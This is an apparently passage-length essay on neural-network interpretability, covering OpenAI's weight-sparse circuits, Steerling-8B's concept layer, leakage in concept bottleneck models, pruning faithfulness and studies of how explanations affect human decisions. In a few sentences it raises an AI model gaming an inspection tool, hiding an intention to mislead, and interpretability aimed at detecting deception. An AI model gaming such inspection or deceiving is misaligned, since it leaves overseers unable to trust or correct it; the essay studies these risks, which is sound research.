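Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to test whether the models were easier to interpret, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. One is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because a programmer adds to a set with `.add` and to a string with `+=`. Others involve telling a `for` loop from a `while` loop, or predicting from a file's name whether the program will read it or write to it.

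For each task, they then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They attached an on-off switch to every *node*, meaning a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. A node that is switched off doesn't go silent. It stays fixed at its average value over the training data, so it can't respond to the particular input. An automatic search chose the switches to minimise

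$$\text{error on the task} + k \times \text{number of nodes switched on}$$

where $k$ sets how much each extra node counts against a circuit. The researchers kept the smallest set of nodes that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent. They measured the size of a circuit by its *edges*, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

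Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code, so the difference isn't just a result of the sparse model being worse. Removing only the circuit's nodes also badly damaged performance on the task. Gao and colleagues accept that fixing nodes at their average values is an imperfect test of whether a pruned circuit describes what the complete model does.

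### How a model closes a quotation

Small circuits are useful only if people can understand them, so the researchers chose three that looked simple and worked through them by hand, taking about a day for each. The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full.

In an attention layer, each earlier position in the text has a *key*, which helps determine how much it influences later positions, and a *value*, which is the information it passes on. The current position has a *query*. The model multiplies the query by each key to get match scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values.

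The quotation circuit works in two steps:

1. An early layer has one neuron that detects opening quotation marks of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second's as the value. The final position therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

With made-up numbers, suppose that the match score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at four other positions. The opening mark's share is

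$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 4} \approx 0.99$$

If the value is +1 for a double quotation mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the layer outputs about +0.99 after a double mark and −0.99 after a single one. The model uses this output to produce the matching closing mark.

The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following connections, without first collecting examples of quotations. Some nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all of the training data, but others did not, so even in this network a label that fits the task may be wrong elsewhere.

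### A mechanism that predicted a mistake

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end, so the model has to track how deeply the list is nested.

The model seems to decide whether to write two closing brackets by averaging. One attention channel is active at every opening bracket. Its query is close to zero, so every position gets the same share of attention, and the output is the number of opening brackets divided by the length of the text. A second attention layer compares this average with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is higher.

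This method can fail on longer passages because it averages the number of opening brackets over the passage's length. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. In a passage of 20 word fragments, two opening brackets give an average of 0.10 and one gives 0.05, so the model correctly distinguishes a nested list from a flat one. But in a passage of 40 fragments, two opening brackets also give 0.05, so the model treats a nested list as a flat one.

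Gao and colleagues made this prediction from the circuit and tested it on the unpruned model. The model failed on long nested lists as predicted, and the failures matched the fall in the average. They also caused the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list. The model counted the stray bracket and closed the list twice.

The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability. Dense models may therefore count by averaging too, though they could fail on the same lists for a different reason. The result is still good evidence for the explanation of the sparse model, because the researchers predicted from its circuit which lists would cause trouble.

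The bracket circuit is also much harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the simplified account leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without examples of the task.

The researchers only partly understand the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. When the code contains `current = set()`, one attention layer copies the name "current" to the position of `set()`. When "current" appears later, a second attention layer finds the position with the matching name and copies the type from there. The algorithm is recognisable, but its concepts don't map neatly onto single nodes.

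### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If the same ratio applied to a dense model that cost $100 million to train, the sparse version would cost $10 billion to $100 billion.

Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think it will never close. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. A sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered, so the chip either multiplies many zeros or uses slower circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the fast circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Training also has to compute changes for weights that are currently zero, to decide which should become nonzero again.

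The researchers got smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The larger model has more places to put its connections and fewer connections per neuron. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also made the circuits smaller, but it made predictions worse. Training on more data improved predictions but generally made the circuits bigger.

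Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has on the order of 100,000 times as many parameters. They hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and use them to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in other models. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complicated tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case cheaper computation wouldn't help.

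### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models might help explain dense ones even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers. They connected the two with *bridges*, which translate the activity at each layer of one model into the corresponding activity of the other. The training aimed to ensure that a calculation that began in one model and finished in the other still gave the dense model's predictions.

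The researchers tested the bridges by editing a single node in the sparse model. They gave the dense model code containing a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's node for the type of mark from "double" to "single", translated the change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make a line ending in `return True` look like one ending in `while True`, had a weaker effect.

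Gao and colleagues call these two edits to a four-layer model preliminary. The edits show that a node in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model calculates it in the same way. The researchers suggest training bridged models on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything a dense model does. This would interpret the dense model after the fact, using a sparse model designed for the purpose.

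### What single weights do

The three circuits explain what some weights do on hand-picked tasks, but the same weights might do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore started from individual weights and asked when each one matters across ordinary text.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules to describe those places. For instance, one weight in a model trained on children's stories mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

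To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applies. Suppose the model's loss is 1.000 normally and 1.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies brings the loss down to 1.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. They also restored the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. If the loss is then 1.009, the weight has 10 per cent of its effect outside the rule. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75 per cent and the second at most 25 per cent. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would pass without explaining anything.

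The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column is the strictest because it requires a reliably high average over ten text samples that were not used to write or choose the rule.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
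| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and differ in whether training forced most weights to zero. On the strictest test, the share of explainable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model. The abstract reports a more favourable range for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent.

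Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no short rule that reliably passed. Some of these weights hardly affect the model, but even among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, only about a quarter had such a rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does there. Knowing that a weight matters near "shouted" doesn't reveal which words it makes more likely or how it interacts with other weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present their measure as a starting point for that reason.

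### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, chose concept alignment and worked at a much larger scale. In February 2026 it released a language model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the model as the first interpretable model that can trace any word fragment it produces to the input, concepts people can understand, and the training data.

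The tracing to concepts depends on a layer near the end of the network. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the design as basically a diffusion model, which fills in blanked-out text over several passes, with a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output. Training encourages some of the autoencoder's features to match concepts that people have labelled. The model also has unknown concepts, which it finds for itself, and a remainder for whatever neither group captures. The score for a possible next word $v$ is the sum of the three:

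$$s_v = \sum_{i\ \text{known}} a_i w_{iv} + \sum_{j\ \text{unknown}} a_j w_{jv} + r_v$$

Here $a$ is how active a concept is, $w$ is how strongly it favours the word, and $r_v$ is the remainder.

Suppose a sentence begins "The patient took her" and the only candidates for the next word are "insulin" and "aspirin". Suppose also that the known concepts "diabetes" and "medication" have activities of 0.9 and 0.5.

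| Contribution | "insulin" | "aspirin" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: diabetes | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.80 | 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45 |
| Known: medication | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.00 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Remainder | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.00 | 1.00 |

A lead of 2 points gives "insulin" a probability of 88 per cent. If a user switches off "diabetes", the totals become 1.20 and 1.45, and the probability of "insulin" falls to 44 per cent. Guide Labs promotes such control as a way to suppress or strengthen a concept without retraining, and to replace thousands of safety training examples.

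The model's readability depends heavily on how much the known concepts contribute to its scores. If most of a score came from unknown concepts and the remainder, the sum would still be exact, but people would learn little from it. The best way to measure the known concepts' contribution is to compare the scores of different words, because adding the same amount to every word's score doesn't change any probability. In the example, known concepts account for 1.85 points of the 2-point lead that "insulin" has. An unknown concept may still be meaningful, but somebody has to work out what it stands for after training, as with any sparse autoencoder.

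### The network beneath the concepts

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says that the concept layer forces every prediction through concepts that people can interpret, but this describes only the last step. The activity of 0.9 for "diabetes" comes out of a large neural network that is as opaque as any other. A doctor can see that the model produced "insulin" because the "diabetes" concept was active, but not what made it active or whether it should have been. If the model planned a rhyme several words ahead, or reasoned from Dallas to Texas to Austin, those steps would happen before the concept layer. Tracing an answer back to parts of the input shows which words mattered, but leaves out what the network did with them.

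OpenAI's sparse models have the opposite strengths. People can follow their calculations from the first layer to the last, at least for a few simple tasks, but the models need hundreds of times more computation. Steerling needs far less because its designers left most of the network unchanged.

Guide Labs trained its model on 1.35 trillion word fragments and reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That is respectable for a new design, and it makes a large loss of ability unlikely. But it doesn't show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because other companies' models also differ in their data and training methods. A better comparison would use two models identical except for that layer.

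Guide Labs calls the overhead a "fixed tax", meaning that it is small and doesn't grow with the model. If the layer always adds 5 per cent to the computation, the overhead will remain proportionally small at any size. But if it adds a constant amount to the loss, making up the difference will take proportionally more computation as models grow, because the loss of a larger model is harder to reduce further. DeepMind's scaling formula implies, as a rough estimate, that making up an added loss of 0.02 takes about 1.8 times as much computation for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. If the model and its data are both ten times larger, the multiple rises to about 3.3.

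Guide Labs has since argued that size helps interpretability. In *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), it reports that larger versions of its models separate human concepts more cleanly and learn them more reliably, the reverse of what most people expect. More training data also helped, by bringing what the company calls human alignment. This doesn't conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data made circuits larger, because Guide Labs measured the quality of the concepts. A model could represent "diabetes" more cleanly while its way of detecting diabetes became more complicated.

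These trends come from a company that sells interpretable models, and they would have to hold at much larger sizes to apply to the leading systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many parameters as Steerling. Steerling, in turn, has hundreds of times as many parameters as OpenAI's sparse models have nonzero weights.

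## Do labelled concepts and small circuits describe what the model really does?

Steerling's concepts and OpenAI's sparse circuits both let people attach names to parts of a model, such as "diabetes" or "detects opening quotation marks". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that naming a part doesn't show what it represents. His example is a standard diagram of cause and effect. The season affects both the chance of rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram look readable, but replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings of letters changes none of the calculations. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect how well someone sleeps.

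Wentworth concludes that interpreting a model means working out what its parts correspond to in the world, and that this is no easier for a diagram than for a neural network. Steven Byrnes agreed about labels but replied that Wentworth's title went too far, because even without labels a much smaller model is easier to interpret, unless both models are enormous.

Wentworth's argument is also weak when the labels belong to a model's inputs. In the three-line arrest model, "age" is the age somebody typed in. The argument is stronger for values that a network computes itself, such as its estimate of bone spurs in an X-ray. Training pushes these values to agree with human labels, but they may also contain other information.

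### How concepts leak

Suppose one network estimates the probability that a handwritten digit is a 4, and a second network uses only that probability to decide whether the digit is odd or even. The pictures are all 6s and 9s, in equal numbers. None of them is a 4, so a correct yes-or-no label would be the same for every picture, and the second network could only guess. But a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 6 does. If the first network gives every 9 a probability of 0.08 and every 6 a probability of 0.01, the second can always be right by answering "odd" when the probability is above 0.05 and "even" otherwise.

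Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define this kind of leakage by the condition

$$I(\hat{c};\, y) > I(c;\, y)$$

where $c$ is the true concept, $\hat{c}$ is the network's value for it, $y$ is the correct answer to the task, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in bits. In the example, the true concept reveals 0 bits about whether the digit is odd and the network's value reveals 1 bit, which is everything. A concept's value can also leak information about other concepts.

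Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran a similar test with real networks. Their concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and their pictures included neither digit. The second network still told odd from even 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so it had not been trained to pass on that information. But its probabilities depended on how closely each picture resembled a 4 or a 5, so they contained some information about the picture's shape.

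They then tried concepts with no meaning, each of which split the pictures in two along a random boundary. With 100 of these, the second network was right 92 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent of the time even when it saw only the true yes-or-no answers. Both results show that a bottleneck can predict well even when its concepts are meaningless, though the second isn't leakage, because the true answers contain the information too.

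Leakage gets worse when both parts of the model are trained together. Mahinpei and colleagues designed a task in which the answer is yes if at least two of three independent numbers are positive, and gave the model concepts for only two of them. Half the time those two have the same sign, which settles the answer. Otherwise the model can only guess, so the true concepts allow at most 75 per cent accuracy. The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90 per cent, so its values for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third number.

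The same thing happens with the knee X-rays. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues had proposed two alternatives to joint training. In sequential training, the second part learns from the first part's finished estimates, and in independent training, it learns from the concept labels that people supplied. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained each version with only one of the ten concepts at a time and compared it with a predictor that knew that concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in grading arthritis.

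| | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value of the concept | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the jointly trained model clearly beat a predictor given that concept's true value, so it was using other information as well, which is called leakage. The independently trained model mostly did about as well as its single concept allowed. With all ten concepts, the independently trained model matched an ordinary network, so a bottleneck can do well on the knee task without relying on leakage.

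Leakage matters most when a person tries to correct the model. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly erase that information, which could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

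### Attempts to stop the leak

Mahinpei and colleagues tried to stop the named concepts from leaking information by giving their model a spare unnamed unit for the missing number, but the unit didn't reliably learn that number and the leakage continued. Forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated didn't help either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry a lot of information about each other.

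A stricter repair rounds every concept to yes or no and trains the two parts independently. Parisini and colleagues consider such a model free of leakage by definition. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps the values continuous but penalises any information beyond the concept. Each yes-or-no concept has a target value of 3 when present and −3 when absent, and training penalises the squared distance from that target. If the network gives two striped birds the values 3.4 and 2.6, the difference might encode their species, so the penalty pushes both towards 3. Almudévar and colleagues report that this made the concepts purer and corrections more dependable than earlier methods.

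No such method can supply information that the concepts lack. For *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird models with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while a model with 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3 per cent. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The leaky model was also trained to give the right answer after somebody had set all its concepts to their true values, which made it respond well to corrections. For a typical species, 4.3 of the leaky model's five most heavily weighted units were also among the strict model's top five concepts, about the same overlap as between two strict models trained from different random starts.

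That is good evidence that the leaky model used its named concepts sensibly, but it doesn't show that those concepts explain its answers, because the model used information from outside the 22 concepts to get at least 25 more birds in every 100 right than the strict one. Keeping that information in separate units is still better than hiding it under "tumour grade", because a doctor can correct the grade without changing the rest and can see that the explanation is partial.

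### Wings, legs and matching patches

A model can also predict a concept correctly from the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which parts of a photograph affected the prediction of each bird concept. The prediction for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the prediction for "leg colour" didn't depend on the leg. The researchers concede that saliency maps are unreliable, but the training data make the result plausible. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that these labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a bird photographed from behind may still have the label "striped breast". A network can therefore do well by recognising the species from any clue and giving its usual leg colour.

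Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet match a patch of the picture with a similar patch from a training photograph instead of using named concepts. But people often disagree with the network's matches. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people looked at 1,984 pairs of patches matched by various prototype networks. They judged the patches conceptually close in 40 per cent of ProtoPNet's pairs and only 43 per cent of the best network's.

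Part of the difficulty is that one example doesn't show which of its properties matters. A patch of a sparrow's head could stand for its colour, its stripes or the shape of its beak. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) tested a version of ProtoPNet that shows several training images for each prototype. People who saw this version's explanations scored 62 per cent on the study's questions, while those who saw the original's scored 51.5 per cent, no better than guessing. ProtoPNet's explanations accurately show how it adds up its points, but most people apparently can't tell what the points are for.

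### Circuits that pruning creates

Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits seem less prone to this problem, because nobody chooses the concepts in advance. Researchers prune the model to the few parts that a task needs and work out what those parts do. In early 2026 another researcher trained small weight-sparse models on children's stories, repeated the pruning, and checked whether the circuits matched what the full models did.

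The main result mostly held up. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model with the same task loss. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but they did much worse on tests of whether they were faithful to the model.

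One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita ran," with "she", or with "he" after a man's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 10 nodes that did this. The researcher then changed the right answers to nonsense, so that "is" had to follow a man's name and "when" had to follow a woman's. No model would have learned that from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95 per cent of the time. The nonsense task needed about three times as many nodes, which is slightly reassuring, but 30 is still so few that someone who found such a circuit might easily think they had discovered something the model does.

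Pruning also changed what some parts of the model did. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned version, it spread its attention evenly over the whole phrase. This still worked because the only remaining nodes it could copy from were active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Another node activated positively for men's names in the full model but negatively for women's names after pruning. A third distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. Someone who labelled these nodes by studying the pruned circuit would have misdescribed what they do in the full model.

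The most telling test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The researcher pruned the model on examples in which the two people were of opposite sexes. A circuit can get all of these right in two ways:

1. It can match the pronoun to the first name, which is correct.
2. It can choose the opposite of the second name's gender, which fails when both people are men or both are women.

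The full model was right 81 per cent of the time on same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the second method. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs got almost every same-gender sentence wrong. So the same procedure, applied to the same model, produced circuits with opposite behaviour depending on the random start.

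One cause is that pruning searches for any combination of parts that gives the right answer, including those that work only because everything else is off. Rescaling makes this easier. Language models adjust the overall size of their activity before the final step. Suppose that ten parts each add 1 in favour of the right word, and that the total activity has a size of 100. After rescaling to a size of 1, the support for that word is 0.10. If pruning keeps one of the ten and leaves a total of only 2, the support rises to 0.50. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at its original level, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. This only partly solved the problem, because the new circuits handled same-gender sentences better in the larger model but worse in the smaller one.

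These results cast doubt on OpenAI's circuits but don't refute them. The researcher switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had fixed them at their average values. The researcher later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though much larger ones. Gao and colleagues had also used their bracket circuit to predict mistakes in the unpruned model, a kind of test that the bad pronoun circuits would have failed. The researcher blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. To find out, somebody would have to find a pruning method that yields faithful circuits and then check whether sparse models still have smaller ones.

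### Do Steerling's concepts drive its answers?

The worry about Steerling is the opposite, because its concepts come from supervision. According to the forum post that described Guide Labs' design, training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. More generally, a model trained to produce good results on an inspection tool may learn to do only that.

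Steerling computes each word's score as an exact sum of contributions, so its explanations cannot fail in the simplest way, which is to show a large contribution from a concept that does not affect the output.

But a variable's name may still be wrong. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* distinguishes causal faithfulness, which means that a variable's stated contribution correctly predicts the effect of changing it, from semantic faithfulness, which means that its name describes it correctly. The company accepts that a variable called "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender, in which case the explanation would be incomplete even though the sum was exact. It also acknowledges that the unexplained remainder could account for most of the model's output, and it uses extra training penalties to discourage both problems.

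Additive scores also can't show whether a concept was the reason the model chose a word. Suppose the layers before the concept layer have already determined that the next word will be "insulin", and then activate "diabetes" because that helps produce the word. Switching off "diabetes" would lower the score by the same amount as if the model had reasoned from the disease to the drug. To tell the two apart, researchers could check whether "diabetes" is active in passages about the disease where the next word has nothing to do with it, and inactive in a passage about bodybuilders misusing insulin.

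Guide Labs trained another model to label passages with more than 33,000 concepts, and Steerling learned from those labels. The labels describe what a text is about, which helps in finding the topics behind an answer. But they give no direct evidence of anything the model represents that the text doesn't show, such as an intention to mislead the reader. Guide Labs doesn't claim that its method makes the whole model understandable.

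### Do interpretable models help people decide?

Even a completely faithful explanation may not improve people's decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, so there was no doubt about how it worked. Some people saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. Some were given a version that used two facts about each apartment and others a version that used eight, but the two versions' predictions were nearly always the same.

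In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Those who could see the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did, even though everyone would have priced ordinary apartments more accurately by copying the model.

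The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the model overestimate its price. The model added \$350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by \$700,000. People who could see the weights, and therefore the cause of the mistake, corrected it less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

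The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. The disadvantage disappeared in a third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment was unusual improved people's estimates and left no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't. The experiments used one simple model, and the participants were members of the public with little at stake. The researchers also used the visible weights to work out how to design the trap. Being able to read a model may help people who have time to study it, as the pneumonia team did, much more than people who have to make one decision after another.

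Bogani and colleagues' 2026 experiments test concepts more fairly, because a concept display describes the particular case, and a reader can check "time pressure: detected" against the email on the screen. In one experiment, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people sorted sparrows into two species. The bottleneck used six concepts, and its two parts were trained independently. It was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

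| What people saw | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| The AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answer. Also showing people its concepts made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in either experiment, but it did help them when the AI was wrong about emails. In those cases, people who saw the concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer.

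About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Those who did mostly changed ones that the model had got wrong. On sparrows, people who changed at least one concept were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for people who saw only the AI's answer, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. But this compares people who chose to make an effort with everybody in the other group. Bogani and colleagues doubt that effort explains the difference, because leaving out people who never changed a concept made no difference in the email experiment. Effort may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with familiar emails, so a better test would require everyone in both groups to examine the picture closely before answering.

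## What scientific understanding of a model would require

In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the two-fact model's weights understood it well enough to guess its predictions. OpenAI's researchers understood their bracket circuit well enough to say which lists would make it fail. These are different kinds of understanding. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what understanding requires, and several have recently applied their theories to neural networks.

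### Four things to understand

Someone studying the small network that learned clock arithmetic might ask why training led it to use waves, which is a question about the learning procedure. They might also ask how the finished network adds any two numbers, or why it answered 2 when given 9 and 5. Other networks might teach people about their subject, so a doctor might study a network that predicts a disease to learn about the disease itself.

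Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Thompson adds in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that people explain phenomena, such as why a pendulum swings, rather than objects. "Explaining a language model" is therefore shorthand for explaining the many things it does, and researchers may explain some of them long before others.

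### Levels and kinds of transparency

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can describe a machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply them to neural networks. For the clock network, they would be:

- *Computational*: what the task is and why it is the right one. The network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 12.
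- *Algorithmic*: how the network represents the numbers and what steps it takes. It treats each number as an angle, with 30° per hour, and adds the angles. 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.
- *Implementation*: how the hardware carries out the steps, in this case by multiplying activity by weights on a chip.

The network stores each angle as the heights of two waves, its cosine and sine, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

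$$\cos(270° + 150°) = \cos 270° \cos 150° - \sin 270° \sin 150° = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

Both 60° and 300° have a cosine of 0.5, so the network also needs the sine, which comes to 0.87 and rules out 300°. (The real network used a clock with 113 numbers and several wave frequencies at once.)

People know nearly everything about a language model at the implementation level, and they know that its basic task is to predict text, but they mostly don't know the algorithm in between. The philosopher Carlos Zednik applied Marr's levels to opaque AI and argued that different people need answers at different levels. A person who was refused a loan wants to know which facts the model responded to and why they bear on the decision, which is a computational question. A developer who has to fix a fault needs to know the algorithm and where the network implements it.

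In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel draws a slightly different distinction, between three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency means knowing which algorithm a program follows, such as adding angles. *Structural* transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, such as which weights multiply the sines and cosines. *Run* transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could discover that by reading the telescope's software.

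Creel argues that each kind can exist without the others. Someone could trace every multiplication in the clock network without noticing the angles. Someone could also understand a program completely and still miss a problem in its data. Risk scores like COMPAS may draw on arrest records, and if the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, neither the formula nor the code will show that bias.

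### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use a model to understand its subject without knowing how the model works inside. She begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two kinds of resident live on a grid, and each moves if fewer than 30 per cent of their neighbours are of their own kind. The grid ends up segregated, even though every resident would have accepted being in a minority.

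The simulation shows how segregation *could* arise. Showing that it did arise this way in a real city requires evidence that people there move for the reason the simulation assumes. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*. The details of the program hardly matter, and Schelling originally used coins on a checkerboard.

She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

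- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. Nobody knows whether its patterns reflect the causes of disease. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups and the model was partly tracking which tests they had ordered.
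- The third guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also relied on grooming and on how people pose, which have nothing to do with that theory.

The networks differ in how much they help people understand, and Sullivan attributes this to link uncertainty and not to opacity.

Sullivan's comparison shows that outside evidence matters, but it can't show that opacity is irrelevant, because all three networks are equally opaque. Opacity can also prevent people from gathering that evidence. The pneumonia researchers knew a lot about the disease, but they couldn't tell what else their network had learned, so they didn't know which links to check. Sullivan points out that people don't need to know how a computer calculates a factorial to use the result. But they do know what a factorial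 is, and nobody has a similarly short description of what Deep Patient calculates.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, makes a related objection. A network's prediction can give people an understanding of why something happened only if the network contains an explanation, and scientists usually don't know whether it does. He accepts that they can still use networks to find clues and then investigate further. It seems right to describe Deep Patient as a source of such clues. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern but aren't meant to capture its causes.

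Sullivan later qualified her position in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), arguing that people need to know more about a model's inferences when mistakes would be more serious.

### Parts, changes, foresight and useful falsehoods

The bracket circuit in OpenAI's small sparse model is a convenient case for comparing theories of understanding.

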